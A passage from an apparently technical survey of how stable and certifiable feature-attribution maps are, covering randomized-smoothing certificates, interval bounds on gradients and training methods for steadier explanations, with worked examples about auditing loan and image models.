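This protection requires the auditor to explain both networks in the same way. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts Integrated Gradients to assumed causal relations between features, states this condition explicitly. If two suppliers choose different reference inputs, their maps can differ even when their networks are identical.

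The price is that the map misses risks that lie in a network's internal computation. Suppose a lender's network computes

x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₂

where x₁ is income, x₂ is neighbourhood, and separate units carry the last two terms. Integrated Gradients gives neighbourhood a score of zero, which is correct because it affects no decision. But if someone changed the weight of −10 to −9 after the audit, neighbourhood would count as much as income. An auditor who inspected the network's weights could see this risk, while one who relied on the map could not.

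Whether this is a flaw depends on what the auditor wants to know. Two networks that agree on every possible input treat every applicant identically, so a map of their decisions should be the same for both. Agreement on real data alone is much weaker, because the networks can still differ on other inputs. If the auditor wants to know how a network might behave after further training or editing, its internal computation matters and a map of the function is the wrong tool. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

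*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that other methods can depend on the implementation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that their scores may carry information about the network's architecture. An auditor might want that information, but it may not necessarily concern the network's reasoning. For example, DeepLIFT's two maps differ only because f and g subtract 1 at different points, and the altered LRP map highlights regions that don't affect the output. Auditors who use methods that look inside a network therefore still need evidence that the differences they find matter.

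### Every model, or this one

Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some models, such as x², no method can provide both continuity and recourse, although for other models some method can. For a single feature, when no applicant is satisfied at the start, they prove exactly when both are possible. The applicants who can be helped must be divisible into two groups, one told to decrease the feature and one told to increase it, with a gap wherever the groups would otherwise meet. For x², everyone can be helped, so there is no gap.

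Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule for reading the maps works for every model in a rich class. The maps may still be informative about a particular model, and an auditor who can rule out some of the models in the class may learn a lot from them.

In the income example, suppose the auditor has established that the model's slope never changes by more than 1 per unit of income. A score of 5 over a distance of 2 means the average slope between the reference and the applicant is 2.5. The slope must therefore be at least 0.5 everywhere between −1 and 1, so a higher income raises the output throughout that range. Models C, D and E all bend too sharply to meet the limit on how fast the slope can change.

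Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a related result for smooth models with many features. They consider methods that are complete, linear in a slightly stronger sense, and give a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output. For any such method and any chosen input x₀,

E(f, x) = ∇f(x₀) × (x − x′) + E(R, x)

The multiplication is feature by feature, x′ is the reference, and R is the error of the linear approximation to f at x₀. If the change in a model's map is at most proportional to the change in its outputs, as with SHAP, the last term is at most a fixed multiple of the model's largest curvature. Methods that meet these conditions must therefore nearly agree on a nearly linear model.

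Low curvature also limits how far an attacker can change the gradient by altering the input, so scores for these models can be both stable and informative. But an auditor cannot assume that the curvature is low, because a developer who knows which reference the auditor will use can build a model like D.

A requirement that one explanation should suit every model causes a different conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when retraining can reverse the order of two correlated features:

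- It matches the order of each model's own attribution scores.
- It is the same for every retrained model.
- It puts every pair of features in order.

If the ranking puts income above debt, it is wrong for a retrained model whose scores put debt above income. Averaging the scores over many retrained models avoids this contradiction because it ranks interchangeable features as tied.

*The Attribution Impossibility* concludes that SHAP audits for indirect discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, because retraining can reverse the verdict. This is a serious problem for an auditor judging the lender's training procedure. An auditor judging the deployed model needs a feature ranking for that model alone, which the theorem does not rule out. A ranking that had to be the same for every retrained model could not reflect any differences between them.

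## What certificates guarantee

A certificate proves that an attribution map is stable, meaning that no change within a stated limit can alter the map by more than a stated amount. Attack experiments cannot prove this. Most certificates for attribution maps rely on randomised smoothing, which uses an average over random noise to derive a limit on how much an attacker can change the map.

### Randomised smoothing for one pixel

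Suppose an auditor wants to prove that a particular pixel will stay among the top 10% after any small change to the image.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image.
2. Compute the map of the noisy image and record whether the pixel scores in the top 10%.
3. Repeat with fresh noise, say 1,000 times, and count how often it does.
4. Work out a lower limit p on the pixel's true probability of being in the top 10%. If it was there 960 times, a standard inequality allows for a sampling error of 0.059, so p is about 0.90 with 99.9% confidence.
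5. If p is above ½, the pixel is in the top 10% for most noisy copies of the image. The same is true for every other image within a distance R of the original, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

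The formula comes from the worst case. Changing the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The attacker gains most if the copies in which the pixel drops out of the top 10% all lie beyond a flat boundary ahead of the centre, at right angles to the move. If those copies make up 10% of the cloud, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.32. Moving the centre by 0.10 then lowers the pixel's probability of staying in the top 10% from 0.90 to 0.81, and moving it by 0.32 lowers it to 0.50. In any other arrangement, the same move lowers the probability less, so the formula holds for any network and any explanation method.

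A radius of 0.32 is small. If image values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this radius can change about 6,700 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by one step each on the usual 255-step scale. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks could change every value by eight steps, a distance of about 12 for an image of this size.

The proof also covers only the majority result over the noisy copies, not the map of the original image. The auditor therefore gets a guarantee about a smoothed explanation, which may be less faithful to the model than the original map.

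### Abstention and testing many pixels

Some pixels score in the top 10% for about half of the noisy copies, and no useful radius exists for them. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by choosing a threshold τ in advance. The method certifies a pixel as important if the probability that it is important is above τ, and as unimportant if the probability that it is unimportant is above τ. Otherwise it abstains and colours the pixel grey. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, every certified pixel has a radius of 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10.

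An image of this size has 50,176 pixels. If each certificate had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 50 could be wrong. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of pixels, so that the whole map has a 0.1% chance of containing any error.

This correction costs less than one might expect, because the sampling error grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, use the formula

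c = √(ln(2n ÷ α) ÷ 2q)

where n is the number of scores, q is the number of noisy copies, α is the permitted chance of error and c is the error to allow for in each score. With 50 copies and α = 0.05, c is 0.19 for one score and 0.395 for all 150,528 input values. To be sure that one score exceeds another, the auditor needs a gap of at least twice c. A gap of 0.79 between scores that run from 0 to 1 is useless in practice. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which lowers c to 0.031.

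Using too few noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if a pixel is important in all 100 copies, we can be 99.9% confident only that its true probability of being important is above 0.93, or above 0.84 after correcting for 50,176 pixels. This is why Anani and colleagues could certify almost nothing at τ = 0.95 with 100 copies. To certify a pixel at that threshold, they would have needed about 350 copies, all in agreement.

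### Overlap of the top features

Levine and colleagues certify how many of the K highest-scoring features stay in the top K. Let h₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th largest score in the smoothed map, with all scores between 0 and 1, and let ρ be the largest distance the attacker can move the input. At least i of the top K features survive if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h₍ᵢ₎) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h₍₂ₖ₋ᵢ₎

The factor of 2 is there because the attack can lower one score and raise the other. With σ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.05, for example, a feature that scored 0.90 will still outrank any feature that scored 0.81 or less.

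The position 2K − i comes from counting. Suppose K is 100 and the 80th feature is certain to stay ahead of the 120th. For fewer than 80 of the original top 100 to stay in the top 100, at least 21 other features would have to enter. Only 19 of them could come from places 101 to 119, so at least two would come from place 120 or below. Those two would have to overtake one of the original top 80, which the condition rules out.

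This theorem gives no useful guarantee for SmoothGrad on ImageNet, even with 8,192 noisy copies. Levine and colleagues obtained one for a variant they call Sparsified SmoothGrad, which sets the highest-scoring fraction of values in each copy's map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. The average for each value is then the share of copies in which it ranks near the top.

Levine and colleagues' ImageNet certificates cover a distance of only 0.03, enough to change 58 of an image's 150,528 values by one step. They also attacked the maps of small photographs with much larger changes. Sparsified SmoothGrad, slightly modified so that the attack could use its gradients, withstood these attacks better than SmoothGrad did. But a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients did about as well as Sparsified SmoothGrad, although its certificate was worthless on ImageNet. A map can therefore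 withstand attacks even when the proof is too weak to certify it.

### The angle between two maps

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, set out to certify cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input. The balls around the original and altered inputs overlap, so only the parts outside the overlap can make the two averages differ. If no map is longer than M, the smoothed map h can shift by at most

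a = M × (volume that lies in only one ball) ÷ (volume of one ball)

From this they derive that the cosine similarity is at least ‖h‖ ÷ √(‖h‖² + a²). For Integrated Gradients, they report limits from about 0.30 to 0.64 on handwritten digits and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. Each certificate uses 100,000 noisy copies and takes about 15 seconds for an ImageNet picture. A limit of 0.30 would be a weak guarantee even if it held, since it would allow the map (1, 0) to become (0.30, 0.95).

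The limit does not hold in general. It would be correct if the map could only shift at right angles to itself, but a shift that also points partly backwards turns the map further. The function f(x) = |x| is a counterexample. Its gradient is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, so with r = 1 the smoothed gradient is 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1. The cosine similarity between these two gradients is −1, but according to the formula it should be at least 0.45.

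A shift in any direction gives a lower limit of √(1 − a²/‖h‖²) when a is smaller than ‖h‖, and no useful limit otherwise. All the values Wang and Kong report are below 0.71, where a is larger than ‖h‖, so their argument does not prove any of them. The only remaining evidence is experimental. On the digits, they attacked 200,000 images for each setting and never breached their limit.

High dimension is part of the difficulty. Two balls of radius 3.5 with centres 0.5 apart overlap almost completely in three dimensions but share practically none of their volume in 150,528 dimensions. Wang and Kong correctly note that the limit approaches 1 as the smoothing radius grows without bound, but the smoothed map then hardly depends on the input.

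### Twelve methods, pixel by pixel

Anani and colleagues applied their certificate for individual pixels to 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet models, four of them convolutional networks and one a vision transformer. They used 100 images, all of which two of the models had classified with high confidence, and 100 noisy copies of each. They measured three things:

- **Robustness.** The share of pixels that they could certify as either important or unimportant.
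- **Localisation.** They placed four pictures of different classes in a grid and computed a map for one class. The score is the share of pixels certified as important that fall in the right picture, so guessing gives 25%.
- **Faithfulness.** They deleted the pixels certified as important, highest first, and recorded how fast the model's confidence fell.

LRP and RISE had the best balance of the three. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and assigns importance to the parts that were visible when the output was high. On input-level maps, LRP and RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, and deleting those pixels lowered the model's confidence fastest. Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels. When Anani and colleagues certified only the top 10% of pixels, LRP, RISE and a method that slides a grey patch over the image all localised almost perfectly.

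Maps computed at a network's final layer and then enlarged were easier to certify because they are coarse. The plain gradient and a close variant, guided backpropagation, had the highest certified share when computed at the final layer of the convolutional networks. These maps were also the least informative, since they showed almost the same grid pattern for every image and localised no better than guessing.

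The deletion test did not detect this failure, because removing the pixels that these two methods marked as important also made the network's confidence fall steeply. Anani and colleagues suggest that deleting pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the network whether or not those pixels matter.

The share of certified pixels can mislead because it also counts pixels certified as unimportant. When only the top 5% of pixels can count as important, a method can score well by certifying the background as unimportant. An auditor should ask for the share of pixels certified as important.

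For most methods, the share fell as the radius grew. To extend the radius from 0.10 to 0.22, Anani and colleagues had to add more noise, which made the maps less steady.

### Bounds on the gradient without noise

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) certifies the gradient of the network itself rather than that of a smoothed copy, and uses no random noise. If an attacker can change every input value by up to ε, the method replaces each value with the interval of values it could take. It passes these intervals forwards through the network and then backwards through the gradient calculation, keeping lower and upper bounds on the possible values at each step. The resulting interval for each feature's score is certain to contain every value the attacker could produce.

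The same calculation works for changes to the weights. A network with two weights in a row, 2 and 3, has a gradient of 2 × 3 = 6. If each weight can change by up to 2.5%, the first lies between 1.95 and 2.05 and the second between 2.925 and 3.075, so the gradient lies between 5.70 and 6.30. Changes of 2.5% to the weights can therefore change the map by about 5%.

The intervals are certain but wider than necessary, because the calculation ignores that one weight can affect several steps at once. The excess width grows from layer to layer, so the method does not scale to networks as large as VGG16, although it takes only about as much computation as four ordinary predictions.

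Even on small medical images, Wicker and colleagues could certify almost nothing about ordinarily trained networks. One such network, for diagnosing pneumonia, resisted their attacks well, but they could not produce a useful certificate for it. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on the total width of the intervals. On medical images of 28 × 28 pixels, they tested changes of up to 0.025 per input value and 2.5% per weight. The certificates guarantee that no such change can make the gradient resemble any of 20 target maps, each with a small bright square near a corner, but they don't rule out other misleading maps.

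Accuracy fell by about 3% for pneumonia, 5% for skin conditions and 20% for blood disorders, but did not fall on two financial datasets. In the blood task, the share of images with a certificate against changes to the input rose from 0% to 73%.

The table compares the four methods.

| Work | What the certificate limits | Changes covered | Computation for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Loss of features from the top K | Input, total distance 0.03 | 8,192 noisy copies |
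| Wang and Kong | Angle between maps (the proof has a gap) | Input, total distance 0.5 to 2 | 100,000 noisy copies |
| Wicker and colleagues | Change in each feature's gradient | Input, 0.025 per value; weights, 2.5% each | About four predictions, after special training |
| Anani and colleagues | Whether each pixel counts as important | Input, total distance 0.10 to 0.22 | 100 noisy copies |

The limits on input changes are not directly comparable. Changing every value of a 28 × 28 greyscale image by 0.025 gives a total distance of 0.7. This is seven times the radius Anani and colleagues usually use, but their images have more than 100 times as many values.

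### Whether the prediction persists when more is revealed

Some researchers use "stability" for a property of the prediction instead of the map. They keep the features an explanation selects, such as the top 25%, and hide the rest. The explanation is stable if revealing more features does not change the model's prediction. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches LIME had selected, but predicted "coral reef" when three more patches were revealed.

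Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, guarantee this property by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier averages the original's outputs over many copies of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature can affect only the copies that keep it, so no class probability can change by more than λ. If the most likely class leads the next by a margin m, the prediction survives the addition of any r features as long as

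r ≤ m ÷ 2λ

With λ = 0.25 and a margin of 0.8, the limit is 1.6, so the guarantee covers one extra feature. Since the margin cannot exceed 1, the guarantee never covers more than two features at this λ. A smaller λ extends the guarantee to more features but hides more of each input, which lowers the classifier's accuracy, especially for the convolutional network ResNet50. Xue and colleagues choose the random masks in a structured way that lets them compute the average exactly from 64 evaluations, so the guarantee has no chance of error. The guarantee is conservative, however. When they searched for added features that would change the prediction, it often stayed the same until half the image had been revealed.

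Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the absolute guarantee with a rate, the share of all additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by drawing additions at random, which works for any classifier without smoothing. To be within ε of the true rate with a chance of error of at most δ, they need

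N ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²

samples. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 738. If the aim is only to show that at most 5% of additions change the prediction, 59 samples are enough, provided that none of them changes it.

Jin and colleagues say the second test also certifies the absolute guarantee, but it does not prove that no addition changes the prediction. They divide each image into 196 patches, of which the explanation selects 49. There are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three of the other 147, so with a 5% failure rate, about 26,000 of them would change the prediction. That failure rate is acceptable if the additions are random, but an adversary would choose one of the 26,000.

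On image models, LIME and SHAP had higher rates than gradient-based methods, and all methods did better than random selection. On a language model, the methods were hard to tell apart.

Both guarantees concern whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction, which is closer to faithfulness. They do not limit how far a map moves when someone alters the input, but they can help an auditor compare models. Suppose an income model scores applicants as 2x₁ and a neighbourhood model scores them as 2x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is neighbourhood. Both models approve scores above 1, and hidden features count as zero. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, an explanation that selects only income is stable for the income model, because the score is 2 whether or not neighbourhood is visible. The same explanation is unstable for the neighbourhood model, because revealing neighbourhood raises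 the score from 0 to 2 and changes the decision. However, the test needs inputs with hidden features, which a model like Slack and colleagues' could detect as artificial.

### A guarantee that the map exposes an attack

An attacker may also want the map to stay the same. For example, someone who changes a few words to get a harmful message past a filter would want the explanation to give those words low scores. Wang and Jia (2026) note in *EnsembleSHAP* that earlier certificates mostly cover attacks that change the map but keep the prediction. Their own certificate covers attacks that change the prediction and are designed to hide the cause.

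The certificate applies to classifiers that take a majority vote over random subsets of the input's words. A word's score depends on how often the subsets that contain it vote for the winning label. Suppose a review has ten words and the classifier uses all 45 pairs. The original label wins by 26 votes to 19, and the attacker changes one word. Only the votes of the nine pairs containing that word can change, and at least four must switch for the other label to win. The changed word therefore gains at least four pairs that vote for the new label, while every other word gains at most one, because it shares only one pair with the changed word.

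The certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of the words changed by the attacker appear among the top e words in the explanation. The guaranteed share rises when the explanation lists more words and falls when the attacker can change more. Because the classifier has already computed the votes, producing the explanation and the certificate adds less than half a second.

In an experiment with film reviews, Wang and Jia inserted trigger words that caused misclassification. Their method's five highest-scoring words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favours their method because they computed the Shapley values for the underlying classifier rather than the vote.

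### Certified maps in an audit

Wang and Jia's certificate is unusual because a constant map would fail it. A fixed list of top positions cannot include the changed words wherever the attacker puts them. In randomised smoothing, by contrast, a constant map gives the same result for every noisy copy, so the true probability is 1 and the radius is unlimited. Xue and colleagues point out that an explanation that selects every feature is always stable in their sense. The near-constant grids in Anani and colleagues' study show that this can happen with real explanation methods.

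The certificates for pixels and top features also guarantee that the map stays almost the same even if an input change within the radius flips the label. This can rule out a change in the map that an auditor would want to see.

A developer who alters a model before the audit risks nothing by having its explanation maps certified against input changes. In Anders and colleagues' altered loan model, the gradient map makes gender look negligible. The map is the same for every applicant, so changing the input cannot change it, and its certificate is valid with an unlimited radius.

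### What a limit on weight changes does to sensitivity

Of these certificates, only Wicker and colleagues' covers changes to the model. Let M be the set of models whose weights are all within 2.5% of the certified model's. The certificate gives an interval of width δᵢ that contains feature i's score for every model in M. Any two models f and g in M have their scores in the same interval, so

|Eᵢ(f, x) − Eᵢ(g, x)| ≤ δᵢ

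The total distance between their maps is at most the sum of the widths. The definition does not require f and g to make the same predictions or use the same features, so the limit applies to every pair in M, including the pairs an auditor most wants to tell apart. A certificate with a total width of 0.3 could not have covered both retrained loan models, whose maps were 0.80 apart on average.

Two models may still be distinguishable when the limit on how far the maps can move is small, because harmless changes may move the maps even less. An ideal certificate would cover harmless changes and exclude harmful ones, but the size of a weight change does not separate them. Retraining from a new starting point may be harmless, yet it usually changes many weights by far more than 2.5%. A much smaller change can be harmful. In the loan network x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is neighbourhood,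 changing the last two weights by 2.5% each, to 10.25 and −9.75, gives neighbourhood a weight of 0.5, half that of income.

For that network, a weight certificate would be more informative than an Integrated Gradients map, which gives neighbourhood a score of zero. The certificate's interval would have to include every neighbourhood score from −0.5 to 0.5, and its width would alert the auditor.

A narrow interval can arise in two ways. The developer may have trained the network so that no small change to its weights affects its gradient much. All the models in M then respond to the features in nearly the same way near x, although they may still differ at other inputs. Alternatively, the explanation method may suppress differences, as a constant map does. The interval is then just as narrow, but the models may respond very differently.

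Wicker and colleagues' certificates are of the first kind. In one experiment, their training method also made a bias easier to see. The researchers changed the labels in two financial datasets to favour the majority group, trained networks on the altered data and measured the sensitive feature's share of the total gradient. This share was higher for networks trained with the interval penalty than for those trained without it. But the penalty pushes a network towards a linear function, so these networks may also have relied more on the sensitive feature.

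A certificate for the submitted model cannot show whether the developer has already manipulated that model. For the altered loan model, changes of 2.5% leave the weight for income between 390 and 410 and the weight for gender below 0.93, so the certificate would confirm the misleading ranking. Wicker and colleagues also note that there is always some model outside the permitted range that can corrupt the gradient. The certificate is more useful to an auditor who has already examined one version of a model and wants to know how much small edits to its weights could later change the map.

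## Experiments that train models to have steadier explanations

SmoothGrad produces steadier explanations, but they describe a blurred copy of the model. If curvature causes the instability, a developer could instead train a model whose output curves less. Its plain gradient would then be steady and still exact for the model in use. Tan and Tian's theorem that robust models have robust explanations, with no loss of faithfulness, supports this approach.

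### A condition on the gradient

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, set out what such a model needs. They call a map robust near x if, for every x′ within a distance δ,

‖E(f, x) − E(f, x′)‖ ≤ λ × ‖x − x′‖

where a smaller λ means a steadier map. For the plain gradient, λ depends on the model's second derivatives. Let ξ be the curvature at x in the direction in which the model bends most. To a first approximation, moving the input by δ changes the gradient by at most δ × ξ. In the earlier example x₁² + x₂², ξ is 2 everywhere. The move from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1), a straight-line distance of 0.141, changes the gradient by 0.283, which is exactly the limit.

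Limiting how fast a model's output changes does not guarantee a steady gradient, as the earlier ripple example showed. Wang and colleagues claim that it does, but their proof divides by the distance between the two inputs, so the limit on λ grows without bound as the inputs get closer. The distinction matters because most robustness training restricts a model's outputs but not its gradients.

Their own training method adds a penalty proportional to ξ to the training loss. Most networks consist of flat pieces, where the second derivatives of the class scores are zero, so the method uses an approximation to the curvature of the loss. With two classes and a predicted probability p, it equals

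p(1 − p) × ‖∇z₁ − ∇z₂‖²

where z₁ and z₂ are the class scores. A network can lower this without becoming any steadier. If it is 99% confident about an image, doubling all its scores cuts the penalty for that image by 96% but leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged.

In practice, the method still made four kinds of gradient map much harder to attack by nearly every measure when tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and it did about as well as adversarial training. An older method that directly penalises changes in Integrated Gradients gave the steadiest maps, but it took longer and reduced accuracy more.

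### Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues compared three ways of training a network. The first was ordinary training. The second was adversarial training, which searches for the change of at most ε per pixel that raises the loss most and then trains the network on the changed image. The third added a smoothing block to the adversarially trained network. The block takes the values A that an early layer produces, blurs them with a filter G, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights C, and adds the result to the original:

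A + C(G(A))

The blur is part of the network, so the plain gradient describes the network exactly.

The tests used three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST), a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing; CIFAR-10; and ImageNette, which contains ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. For each dataset, Bhusal and colleagues computed maps for 1,000 test images that all three networks had classified correctly. The table gives the results for the plain gradient. Sparsity is close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the importance. ROAD measures faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels, filling the gaps using neighbouring pixels and recording how far the model's performance falls.

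| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Relative output stability (lower is better) | ROAD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| FMNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| FMNIST | With smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
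| CIFAR-10 | With smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | With smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and it made them steadier when random noise changed the image but not the prediction. The smoothing block made them even steadier. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability on all three datasets. Smoothing reversed about two thirds of that decline on FMNIST and four fifths on ImageNette, but only a twentieth on CIFAR-10.

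The choice of filter mattered too. On FMNIST, a median filter lowered the plain gradient's score to 10.01, which was better than with ordinary training, but it raised the Integrated Gradients score to 11.94, compared with 9.19 for adversarial training alone.

Relative output stability is the largest value, over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class, of

‖(E(f, x) − E(f, x′)) ÷ E(f, x)‖ ÷ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

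where z is the list of class scores and the division by E(f, x) is feature by feature. A small constant replaces the denominator if the scores hardly move.

Both divisions in the measure make adversarial training score worse. The first divides the change in a pixel's score by its original score, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 is a relative change of 1, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 is a relative change of only 0.02. A sparse map has more scores near zero, where small changes produce large relative changes. The second divides by the change in the model's outputs, which adversarial training aims to keep small. The measure can therefore worsen while the map becomes steadier. Bhusal and colleagues interpret the rise as a trade-off between sparsity and stability, but they report only the combined ratio, so the rise could come largely from these divisions.

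There is no sign in the ROAD scores that smoothing made the plain gradient less faithful, but the score for Integrated Gradients on FMNIST fell from 0.31 to 0.28. ROAD scores are also hard to compare across networks, because a network that fails easily when pixels are missing can score well even with a mediocre map.

### What people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues showed plain gradient maps of 20 images to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

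| | Ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

These ratings measure how convincing the maps looked. Nobody asked the students what the network had used, so their answers could not be checked for accuracy. One student praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object", but if a network recognises ships by the water around them, its map should highlight the water. A developer who wanted to mislead an auditor would aim for the kind of map that these students trusted. Yeh and colleagues' experiment with animals and captions was a better test of faithfulness because participants had to identify which half of the picture the model relied on.

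### How adversarial training changes the features a model uses

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a theory of why the maps become sparse. In a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂, an attacker who can change each feature by ε can move the output by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|)

Training against this attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, a penalty statisticians use to set unneeded weights to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer networks, using a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks, training converges to a classifier that, among those with the lowest possible expected loss, best balances low complexity with a small average sum of absolute gradients.

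The penalty can change which features a model uses. Suppose a neighbourhood score x₂ is always half of an income score x₁. The models x₁ and 2x₂ then give every applicant the same output. The attacker can shift the first model's output by ε and the second's by 2ε, so adversarial training would replace the neighbourhood model with the income model. The gradient map would change from (0, 2) to (1, 0), and both maps would be correct. The theorem assumes that data occur throughout the input space, so it does not cover cases like this, where one feature determines another. The calculation for linear models still applies.

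### Six training methods compared

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) compared six methods on ImageNette. They searched for the small input change that turned the normalised attribution map furthest while hardly changing the predicted probabilities. Their measure of sensitivity is close to 0 if the map keeps its direction and can reach about 2 if the map reverses. The table gives results for the gradient maps of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

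| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother units added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
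| Training against changes to the weights | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The steadiest maps came from a ResNet50 whose accuracy had fallen to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity would have ranked this network first.

A high learning rate gave nearly the best results without extra computation, whereas the penalty on gradients made training about four times slower. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training tends to end where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input, a small change to the input has much the same effect as a small change to those weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a higher learning rate lowers the curvature with respect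 to the input, under several assumptions about how training behaves near its end.

Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy in Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiment, although it reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points in Bhusal and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset. One likely reason for the difference is that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained on the original images as well as the altered ones.

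These gains often did not extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the map can move furthest when the model can concentrate its attention on one part. With two parts, an attack that shifts attention from (1, 0) to (0, 1) moves the map by 1.41. If attention can never be more uneven than (0.6, 0.4), the map can move by at most 0.28. The map would be most stable if it always gave every part the same weight. High learning rates produced more concentrated attention, and therefore less stable maps.

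### Protecting the order of the top features

Users often look only at the few features with the highest scores, and a small change to the scores can reorder them. R2ET, a method from Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, therefore trains a network to keep the same features in the top k. It minimises

classification loss − λ₁ × (sum of the gaps between each top-k score and each other score) + λ₂ × (curvature)

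Both added terms follow from a limit on the attacker. Feature i is certain to stay ahead of feature j if the input moves by no more than

(gap between their scores) ÷ (fastest rate at which the gap can change)

If the gap is 0.2 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the order cannot reverse within a distance of 0.1. Doubling the gap or halving the maximum rate of change doubles this safe distance. R2ET adds two extra passes through the network for each update, while a typical adversarial search takes about 40 steps.

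The table shows the percentage of the top k features that stayed in the top k under an attack on their ranking. The first three datasets are tabular, with 16 to 28 features, and k is 8. For MNIST (handwritten digits), ADHD (brain networks) and CIFAR-10, k is 50. The adversarial training in this comparison used inputs altered to change the explanation.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Curvature term only | Gap term only | Both terms (R2ET) |
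|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 68.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 80.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |

The gap term helped most on data with few features, while lower curvature helped more on images. On Bank, R2ET, which uses both, did worse than ordinary training, while the gap term alone kept every top feature in place. Chance overlap also inflates the percentages for tabular data. COMPAS has 16 features, so two random lists of eight would share four on average.

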